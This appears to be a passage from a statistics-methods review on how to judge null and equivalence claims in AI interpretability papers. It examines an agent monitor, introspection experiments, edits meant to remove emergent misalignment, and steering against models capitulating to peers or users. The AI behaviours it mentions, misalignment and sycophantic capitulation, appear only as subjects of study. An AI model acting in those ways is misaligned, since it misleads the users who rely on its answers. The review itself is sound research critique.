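Zhang and Yang are inconsistent about the second row of the table. In their discussion of equivalence, they say that a result with a bound as wide as 0.427 should count as inconclusive. But they label the same comparison "null" in their table of results, and they describe the first finding as one that "a replication killed".

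The interval, −0.493 to 0.329, contains the original estimate of 0.214, so it doesn't support such a strong conclusion. If the true effect were that large, a replication with this much noise would have detected it only about a quarter of the time, even with the prespecified one-sided test. The two estimates differ by 0.296, and if they are independent, the 95% interval for the difference is roughly [−0.14, 0.74]. The replication did not refute the original finding, which came from an exploratory analysis and remains unconfirmed.

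### An inconclusive result reported as one

Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, drew the more cautious conclusion from several null results. Their monitor checks what software tools return to an AI agent and, when a result looks faulty, attaches a warning and a list of other tools to try. In their main experiment, this raised the share of tasks completed from 10.9% to 28.1%.

They then ran controls to find which parts of the warning mattered. Several showed no significant difference, and for each they estimated the MDE by simulation, getting values between 17 and 23 percentage points. They concluded that these nulls could not be interpreted as equivalence. That seems right, because the monitor's whole benefit was 17 points, so by these estimates the controls could reliably detect only differences at least about as large as the main effect.

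But their intervals are more informative than their MDEs. The table gives four of the comparisons, in percentage points. The last column is 2.80 times the standard error implied by the interval's width.

| Comparison | Pairs | Difference | 95% interval | Simulated MDE | MDE implied by the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific warning instead of a general one | 114 | −2.6 | [−11.4, 6.1] | 18 | 12.5 |
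| Warning on the faulty result instead of a later one | 114 | +0.9 | [−4.4, 6.1] | 18 | 7.5 |
| Monitor on tasks without faults | 114 | 0.0 | [−5.3, 5.3] | 17 | 7.5 |
| Monitor on retail tasks with wrong payment totals | 50 | 0.0 | [−16, 16] | 23 | 23 |

The two kinds of MDE agree in the last row but differ by a factor of more than two in the middle rows, possibly because very few pairs in those controls had different outcomes. On the tasks without faults, the monitor rescued five and spoiled five out of 114. An effect large enough to detect would change the outcome of more pairs, which would add noise that the observed interval doesn't include.

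The interval for tasks without faults excludes an average loss or gain of more than about five points. If Panthi and Abdelfattah had set in advance a margin of eight points, about half the monitor's main benefit, that interval would have passed an equivalence test. Without a preset margin, the interval still bounds the average effect but doesn't formally establish equivalence. The retail comparison would have been inconclusive with any reasonable margin.

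### Comparing two effects

Researchers also misuse the MDE when they compare two interventions. If one effect is above its MDE and the other is below, they may conclude that only the first intervention works, even though the two effects could be almost equal.

Reblitz-Richardson made this mistake and later corrected it. In the experiment that copied activations between matched requests in OLMo-3, one patch's effect exceeded its minimum detectable effect with 11 pairs, and a comparison patch's did not. Reblitz-Richardson concluded from this that refusal relies on features outside a small set of moral directions.

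With 23 pairs, the MDE was 0.0238. The table gives the change in the refusal measure for each patch.

| Part of the activation copied | Change in refusal |
|---|---|
| All of it | −0.083 |
| Everything outside the moral directions | −0.064 |
| Only the moral directions | −0.028 |
| A single harm direction | −0.026 |
| Random directions | −0.001 |

The effects of every patch except the random one now exceeded the MDE, so the categorical difference had disappeared. With 11 pairs and the same effects and spread, the MDE would have been about 0.034. The effect of the patch outside the moral directions would have exceeded it and the effect of the patch inside them would not, even though the model was the same.

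Reblitz-Richardson corrected this by comparing effect sizes directly. The moral directions accounted for 34% of the full patch's effect on refusal and 52% of its effect on the model's moral judgement. The revised verdict, that they transfer less of the refusal effect than of the judgement effect, describes a difference of degree, which needs its own interval. In the paper's later comparison of such ratios, with 42 pairs, the interval still included zero.

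In a simpler comparison, copying only the moral directions moved refusal by 0.031 more than copying the random ones, with a paired interval of [0.020, 0.043], which excludes zero. A claim that two interventions differ requires an interval for the difference. When both interventions use the same inputs, the team should subtract one effect from the other on each input before computing that interval, treating documents as clusters when inputs share a document.

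The revised verdict also changed after a further experiment copied 1, 3, 8 and 16 directions. The share of the judgement effect rose from 0.05 to 0.66, but the share of the refusal effect levelled off at about 0.3 from three directions onwards, roughly what the harm direction achieved alone. The comparison at one fixed size could not have shown this pattern.

### Null claims about many layers

Interpretability papers often make null claims about every layer of a model or about a long list of components. The right correction for multiple tests depends on whether the claim is that all of them are null or that some are.

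Suppose the team ablates a direction at each of 32 layers in turn and wants to claim that the effect is negligible at all of them. It has to pass the equivalence test at every layer, but each test can stay at the 5% level. If the effect at layer 12 is actually as large as the margin, the team will make the false claim only if the test at layer 12 wrongly passes. That happens at most 5% of the time, and having to pass the other 31 tests can only make a false claim rarer.

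This claim is safe without a correction, but it is hard to establish. With 58 documents, a layer where the ablation does nothing has an 80% chance of passing. If the results at different layers were independent, all 32 would have less than a one in a thousand chance of passing together, and raising that chance to 80% would take about 126 documents. Results from the same documents are usually correlated across layers, which makes the problem less severe, but a team that plans its sample size for a single layer will probably fail to establish the claim for all 32.

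If the team wants to list the layers where the effect is negligible, each listed layer is a separate claim, and any of the 32 tests could produce a false one. If the true effect equalled the margin at every layer, uncorrected tests would wrongly list one or two layers on average. If the results were also independent, the chance of wrongly listing at least one layer would be 81%.

The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of layers. The team then needs to fit the 99.7% interval inside the margin, which extends 2.95 standard errors from the estimate, instead of the 90% interval, which extends 1.64. This limits the family-wise error rate, which Patra and Jha define as the chance of any false positive, here a layer that the team wrongly certifies as null. The same correction covers the weaker claim that at least one unnamed layer is negligible.

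For a long list, the team may prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of wrong entries among the layers it lists. That allows some mistakes in exchange for more power.

Correcting significance tests for multiple comparisons does not support a null claim. The correction makes more results non-significant, so a team that read those as nulls could claim more of them by running more tests. Zhang and Yang applied a false discovery correction to 11 results. One of them, a change in scores between two versions of the Gemma model, had a p-value of 0.045 and was no longer significant after the correction, though they called it suggestive. Its estimate was still 0.303 standard deviations, with an interval of [0.014, 0.607], which is far too large to count as a null by any reasonable margin.

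To claim that "only layers 10 to 14 matter", a team needs corrected significance tests for those five layers and equivalence tests for the other 27. If the team chose the five after seeing the results, the equivalence tests need correcting too, because the results also determined which 27 layers the team calls null.

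## Judging published null claims

A reader can judge a published null result by asking what margin the researchers set, what they counted as an independent unit, whether the interval fits inside the margin, whether a positive control worked, and which models and inputs the claim covers. The works below are one forum post and recent preprints, several by a single author, so their results may still change.

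*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* asked eight models whether their own computation had changed. Nadaf tested whether an edit to a model's weights could remove misalignment without other damage. Hu (2026), in *One Axis, No Brake*, tried to make models resist misleading peers without making them ignore helpful ones. The table gives a verdict on six null claims from these papers.

| Null claim | Source | Margin | Positive control | Verdict |
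|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two 7B models' answers carry no information about a change to their computation | *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* | Read off the data | Worked, but with a very strong effect | Bounded for these models and this question |
| The same for the other six models | *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* | None for single models | None in these models | Inconclusive |
| A weight edit does not reduce misalignment selectively | Nadaf | ±0.4σ, set in advance | Had a smaller effect than the margin | Inconclusive |
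| Removing a random subspace during training does not reduce misalignment | Nadaf | – | Worked | Bounded for one random subspace |
| Steering does not separate harmful from beneficial changes of answer, in models up to 8B | Hu | ±0.05, set in advance | Shows that steering works, but not that the test detects a selective effect | Negligible by the preset margin |
| The same at 32B | Hu | ±0.05 | The same | Inconclusive |

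### Asking models whether their computation had changed

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* gave each model ordinary benchmark questions. While the model read a question, the software altered one part of its internal activity, usually the residual stream at layer 16. The model then had to say whether its computation had changed. Every altered run was paired with an unaltered run on the same question, so a model could not gain by always answering "yes".

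The study measured success by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen altered run scores higher than a randomly chosen unaltered one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. For yes-or-no answers, AUROC equals 0.5 + (H − F)/2, where H is the share of "yes" answers in altered runs and F is the share in unaltered runs.

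The largest dataset had 11,216 pairs of runs and an AUROC of 0.5007. The models answered "yes" 0.14 percentage points more often when something had changed, which is about 16 more "yes" answers.

The study set no margin in advance but reported exclusion bounds, which put the advantage over guessing below 0.15 percentage points of AUROC (p < 0.0001), or below 0.11 points at the 5% level. An exclusion bound doesn't usually show that an effect is negligible, but these are small enough to fall within almost any sensible margin. The paper argues that no monitoring system could use a signal that ranks about one extra case in a thousand correctly.

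### Why the bound is so tight

The published p-values imply a standard error of about 0.02 points. If the scores had varied freely and independently, the standard error would have been √(1/(6 × 11,216)), or about 0.4 points. The exclusion bound at the 5% level would then have been about 0.7 points instead of 0.11. The true bound could be even higher, because the pairs came from at most 384 different questions.

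The standard error is so small because the answers hardly varied. If the pairs were independent, a standard error of this size would imply that the model answered differently in only about 20 of the 11,216 pairs. Answers also varied little in the study's smaller comparison of eight models. In every usable run, altered or not, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reported no change. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 reported a change in 95% of altered runs and 90% of unaltered ones.

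A constant answer carries no information, so the bound is correct for the answers these models gave. But the bound would be just as tight if a model had a useful internal signal that was too weak to make it answer "yes". Reblitz-Richardson's flip test had a similar problem, because no reply flipped although every underlying score had moved.

Qwen's stated confidence suggests that something like this happened. Its average confidence in the answer "no change" was 0.86 in unaltered runs and 0.62 in altered ones. Confidence separated the two kinds of run with an AUROC of 0.647 (interval [0.572, 0.723]). The paper treats this result as established and therefore limits its null claim to the yes-or-no answer.

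That finding also needs caution because it was the largest of eight estimates, with no correction for choosing the largest, and its interval treats every run as independent. The roughly 96 runs in each condition came from only 24 questions, each repeated with two random seeds and two timings of the intervention. In the worst case, where the four runs of a question gave no more information than one, the interval would be about twice as wide, roughly [0.50, 0.80], and would just reach chance.

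### Answers that could not be scored

Some answers were unusable because they didn't follow the required format. The main analysis dropped any pair that contained one, and a second analysis counted each unusable answer as "no change".

The paper reports this comparison in d′, a measure from research on perception:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. d′ is zero when a model outputs "yes" equally often in both conditions. d′ changed from 0.004 to −0.122 with the second coding, a shift of roughly two percentage points in AUROC, which is more than ten times the published bound.

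The shift is negative because altered runs produced unusable answers more often, so more of them counted as "no change". It therefore isn't evidence that the models could detect the alteration. The paper's main conclusion holds under both codings, but the two-sided claim that discrimination lies within 0.15 points of chance does not. A bootstrap over questions can't include the uncertainty about how to score unusable answers, because it applies the same scoring rule in every resample.

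### What the fine-tuned control establishes

The positive control was a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained to report this kind of intervention. It was trained on 400 directions and tested on 100 new ones. It correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones, for a d′ of 5.15.

A d′ of 5.15 is the highest value the test could give. Perfect scores would make d′ infinite, so the study replaces a rate of 100% with 99.5% and a rate of 0% with 0.5%. These rates correspond to z-scores of 2.576 and −2.576, and d′ is the difference between them. With 100 correct answers out of 100, the true error rate in each condition could still be about 3%.

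This control shows that the scoring works when a model reports the alteration reliably. It doesn't show that the question can elicit a report from a model without such training, because the control model was trained on exactly that task. To test sensitivity to smaller effects, a control could use a partly trained model that is right only slightly more often than chance.

The study also checked whether the intervention left anything to report. Linear probes on layer 16 activations distinguished altered from unaltered runs with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen and 75.0% in Mistral, on 48 test examples each. At the later layers tested, the probes made no errors. The null result therefore can't be explained by the intervention leaving no trace, an explanation that many null results in interpretability can't rule out.

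### Which models the claim covers

The abstract gives the 0.15-point bound after describing eight models, but all 11,216 pairs came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (7,570) and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 (3,646). The comparison of all eight models had 508 usable pairs, with 10 to 94 per model.

Phi-4 had only 88 pairs and reported a change in about 30% of altered runs. If its answers were independent, the standard error of its AUROC would be about 3.4 points and its minimum detectable effect nearly 10 points. The experiment could have missed a rise of 15 percentage points in Phi-4's rate of "yes" answers after a real alteration.

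Pooling the models doesn't solve this. The pooled d′ was 0.000, with an interval of [−0.041, 0.043], but the separate estimates ranged from −0.431 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B to 0.531 for Gemma-2-9B-IT. The pooled estimate could be near zero because no model could detect the alteration or because positive and negative effects cancelled. Noise is the more likely explanation for most of the spread, since Mistral's d′ was 0.370 on 74 pairs but only 0.022 on its 3,646 pairs.

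The sample size for a claim about models in general is eight, however many trials each model runs. If the eight were a random sample of open-weight models and the study had correctly found that none had the ability, the share of such models with the ability could still be as high as 31%, since 0.69⁸ is about 0.05. The eight are not a random sample, as the paper acknowledges, but its abstract refers to the inability of current open-weight models to introspect.

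The type of intervention matters too. A further test on three models covered attention heads, sparse autoencoder features and layers from 8 to 31, and found a d′ of 0.022 with an interval of [0.000, 0.046]. The study also asked models to name the altered layer. In 967 of 1,184 altered runs the model said it could not, so the paper rightly treats this as a refusal to answer rather than another null.

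### No introspection in Llama 3.1 405B

A forum report on a much larger model, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, also found no introspection, but its design was weaker. The report describes an attempt to repeat an experiment in which Jack Lindsey inserted a concept into the activations of Anthropic's Claude models and asked whether they noticed an injected thought. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials, meaning that they noticed the injection, named the concept, did so immediately and remained coherent.

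Llama succeeded in none of 400 trials and gave no false alarms in 80 trials without an injection. Pooling all 400 trials gives an upper bound of about 0.75% on its success rate. But those trials covered two concepts, five strengths and two versions of the prompt, with 20 trials for each combination. Claude's 20% came from its best setting, so the fair comparison is with Llama's best setting. Zero successes in 20 trials gives an upper bound of about 14% there, which is still below 20% but much closer to it.

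The more serious problem is that no tested strength seemed to allow a success, so repeating these trials would only have produced more zeros. At low strengths the text was coherent but the concept did not appear, and at high strengths the model named the concept, but its text made no sense and so failed the coherence requirement.

The replication had no positive control either, so nobody had shown that the same code and scoring could produce a success in any model. The experimenter also compressed the model to fit on rented hardware and used different injection software, and the post lists both as possible reasons for the failure. One model that lacks an ability refutes the claim that all large models have it, but only if the test would have detected the ability. The post also tentatively suggests that Anthropic's training explains the difference, but comparing one company's models with a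 single model from another can't establish that.

### An edit that was meant to remove misalignment

Nadaf asked whether a model has a separate disposition to misbehave that could be deleted without harming its ability to play a bad character on request. Nadaf edited the weights of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to remove one direction at each of three layers.

One score measured how strongly the model preferred a misaligned answer to an aligned one, and a second measured how well it could voice a bad character when asked. Selectivity is the fall in the first score minus the fall in the second, so a useful edit would have clearly positive selectivity. The estimated selectivity was −0.227, in natural-log units of probability.

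Nadaf set an equivalence margin of ±0.4σ before the run, where σ is the standard deviation of the changes in score. The interval, [−0.334, 0.139]σ, fits inside the margin, and the minimum detectable effect was 0.335σ. On these figures, the result looks like a successful equivalence test.

The interval treated every row as independent, but the 195 rows behind the first score came from 75 prompts, each with two or three alternative answers. The 120 rows behind the second came from 24 items, each in five framings.

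If rows from the same prompt were completely dependent, allowing for this in the first score alone would multiply the minimum detectable effect by √(195/75), giving about 0.54σ. Allowing for it in both scores, assuming they vary equally, would raise the figure to about 0.68σ.

Much weaker dependence would also change the conclusion. The paper's rule requires the 95% interval to fit inside the margin. If the two scores vary equally, an intraclass correlation of about 0.2 would put the lower end of that interval below −0.4σ. Under the more common rule, which uses the 90% interval, the result would still pass with a correlation of up to about 0.45.

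Nadaf found and reports this problem. When the data were recomputed by prompt, the interval no longer fit within the margin, and the minimum detectable effect rose above it. The paper concludes that the result is a failure to reject and that it provides no equivalence bound. One table caption still labels it an equivalence result, so a reader who looked only at the table would think the paper makes the stronger claim.

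The appendix also says that the edit "establishes an absence, not a bounded absence". This is still too strong because, by the paper's own rule, a non-significant result below the minimum detectable effect shows only that the design could not detect the effect.

### A margin wider than the control's effect

The size of the margin is a separate problem. Comparing the raw interval, [−0.838, 0.347], with the standardised one gives a σ of about 2.5, so the margin of ±0.4σ was about ±1.0 in the original units.

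Nadaf included several comparison edits to show that the measurement could change. The strongest removed the main direction for playing a character. It reduced that ability by 0.80 and the misalignment score by only 0.05, for a selectivity of −0.75. The paper describes this as a large effect, but it would count as negligible under the ±1.0 margin. The design would have detected an effect of 0.75 only about 70% of the time even if every row is treated as independent, and about 23% of the time if rows from the same prompt are treated as completely dependent.

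The comparison edits seem a better yardstick for the margin than the effect of fine-tuning on bad advice. Fine-tuning raised the same misalignment score by about 30, which gives the margin some support because a change of 1.0 is small in comparison. But the edit acted on the original, well-behaved model, which had much less misalignment to remove. The comparison edits acted on that model too.

None of the comparison edits had a positive selectivity, so they don't show that the measurement would detect the positive selectivity a defender hopes for. The paper's two other attempts to edit the finished model also failed. All three attempts converted activation directions into weight changes in the same way, so together they are weaker evidence than three independent failures would be. Nadaf acknowledges this and limits the conclusion to edits of that kind.

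### Random directions as null results

The same paper's random comparison for the persona subspace gives a much better null result. Removing a random subspace of the same rank as the persona subspace throughout fine-tuning left the rate of misaligned answers at 27.5%, compared with 27.7% without removal. The ratio of the two rates was 0.993, with an interval of [0.924, 1.070] computed over 83 groups of prompts.

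The data therefore rule out an average reduction larger than about 8% of the original rate. Removing the persona subspace with the same code at the same layers reduced the rate by 100%. This is a bounded null with the right unit and a control that plainly worked, although the control's effect was far larger than 8%.

The interval covers only one random subspace, so it shows how the result might vary with other prompts but doesn't show how it might vary with other random draws. In a formal test that ranks the persona subspace against random ones, a single random draw can't give a p-value below 0.5, and reaching 0.05 takes 19 draws. The difference here is so large that chance seems an unlikely explanation. A more plausible objection is that the random subspace carried less of the model's activity, so removing it caused less disturbance. Nadaf states that no control matched the two subspaces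 on how much activity they carried.

The random directions in Reblitz-Richardson's 23-pair patching experiment are a similar case. They changed refusal by only −0.001. If the minimum detectable effect of 0.0238 applies to them and was 2.80 standard errors, the 90% interval for their effect was about [−0.016, 0.014].

That interval would just fit inside a margin of one fifth of the full patch's effect (0.017), because the estimate happened to fall very close to zero. The design could not reliably detect an effect of that size. If the true effect were zero and the experiment were repeated, the new interval would have only about a one in five chance of fitting inside the margin.

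### Steering models away from harmful conformity

Hu studied how a language model responds to disagreement from other models. The model answered a multiple-choice question, saw how many of the others had chosen a different answer, and answered again. Hu counted a change of answer as harmful if the first answer had been right and beneficial if the change corrected a mistake.

Hu tried to reduce only the harmful revisions by steering the model along a direction in its activations that tracks whether its answer is correct. Hu measured the gap |ΔH − ΔB|, where ΔH is the change in the rate of harmful revisions and ΔB is the change in the rate of beneficial ones. A gap near zero means steering changes both rates by about the same amount.

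Hu preregistered the equivalence test with a margin of ±0.05. For models of up to 8 billion parameters, the gap was within the margin across the range of steering strengths that Hu considered usable. Finding the direction with a sparse autoencoder instead gave the same result in Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of questions. Of the null claims here, this one comes closest to following the procedure in the previous section.

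Passing such a test can take a lot of data. Suppose a model first answers 70% of the questions correctly, and steering changes the outcome for 10% of the questions in each group, equally often in each direction. With 200 questions, the standard error of the gap would be about 0.049. The 90% interval would extend 0.080 to either side, so it could never fit inside ±0.05. An 80% chance of passing when the true gap is zero would take about 1,640 questions. With far fewer questions, passing would be likely only if steering changed very few answers.

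That calculation adds the variances of the two rates, which assumes the rates are independent. The assumption is reasonable for one model at one steering strength, because each question belongs to only one of the two groups. It would fail in an analysis that pooled several strengths or peer panels, because the same questions would appear repeatedly. Such an analysis should cluster by question.

The margin also has to suit the size of the steering effect. Suppose steering cut harmful revisions by four percentage points and left beneficial ones unchanged. A designer would want this selective effect, but the gap of 0.04 would count as negligible under a margin of 0.05. That margin is convincing only where steering moves both rates by much more than five points. Hu reports that steering clearly changed how often models revised their answers, so the intervention worked. However, the study had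 no control with a known selective effect, such as a simulated filter that blocks a fixed share of harmful revisions only.

At 32 billion parameters, the largest gap was 0.07. Beneficial revisions were rare there, so the rate could not fall much. Hu declined to treat this as a clean equivalence test and called the result consistent with the null. Hu was right to be cautious, but 0.07 is outside the margin, so "inconclusive" would be a better description. Hu was less careful in the paper's list of contributions, claiming there that the two rates stay together up to 32B.

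Other null claims in the main text are reported without a margin. Hu reports that showing or hiding the peers' confidence makes no difference when groups of models settle on a wrong answer, and that adding more agents does not help. In another comparison, the majority outvoted a correct minority on 71% to 100% of the relevant questions, but each figure came from only about 5 to 21 questions. If the majority won on all five of five questions, the true rate could be as low as 55%. These results may well be correct, but they have much less support than the steering result.

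### An ablation that works in one model and not in another

A paper that claims a direction "emerges with scale" needs null results for the smaller models. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* makes this claim in its title about a direction involved in giving way to the user. A reader can judge such a claim by checking whether the ablations that seemed to do nothing could have detected the effect found elsewhere.

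Suppose ablation lowers the rate of giving way by 4.8 percentage points in a large model and has no visible effect in a small one. If the ablation changes the outcome on 10% of questions, the standard deviation of the per-question differences is about 0.31, and detecting a 4.8-point effect with 80% power takes about 330 questions. If it changes the outcome on 20%, detecting the same effect takes about 670. With only 100 questions and outcomes changing on 10% of them, the experiment would miss an effect of that size two times out of three.

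The way a study selects questions can also reduce its power. The capitulation study keeps only questions that the model answered correctly in both conditions. Small models usually answer fewer questions correctly, so this rule tends to leave the least data for the models where the null claim requires the most. Out of 500 questions, the study would keep at most 400 for a model that answers 80% correctly and at most 200 for one that answers 40% correctly. The power to detect a 4.8-point effect would be about 87% with 400 questions and 58% with 200.

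The rule also limits the result to questions on which the model's knowledge survived the ablation. The ablation helps determine which questions those are, so the two models may end up with quite different sets.

A claim that the two models differ also needs an interval for the difference. Suppose the small model's estimate is exactly zero on 200 questions. Its 95% interval is about ±4.4 points, which excludes the large model's estimate of 4.8, but that estimate is also uncertain. If the large model was tested on 400 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 2.7 points and the p-value is about 0.08. The data would suggest, but not confirm, that the effect grows with size, and two models would be too few to separate the effect of size from that of their other differences.
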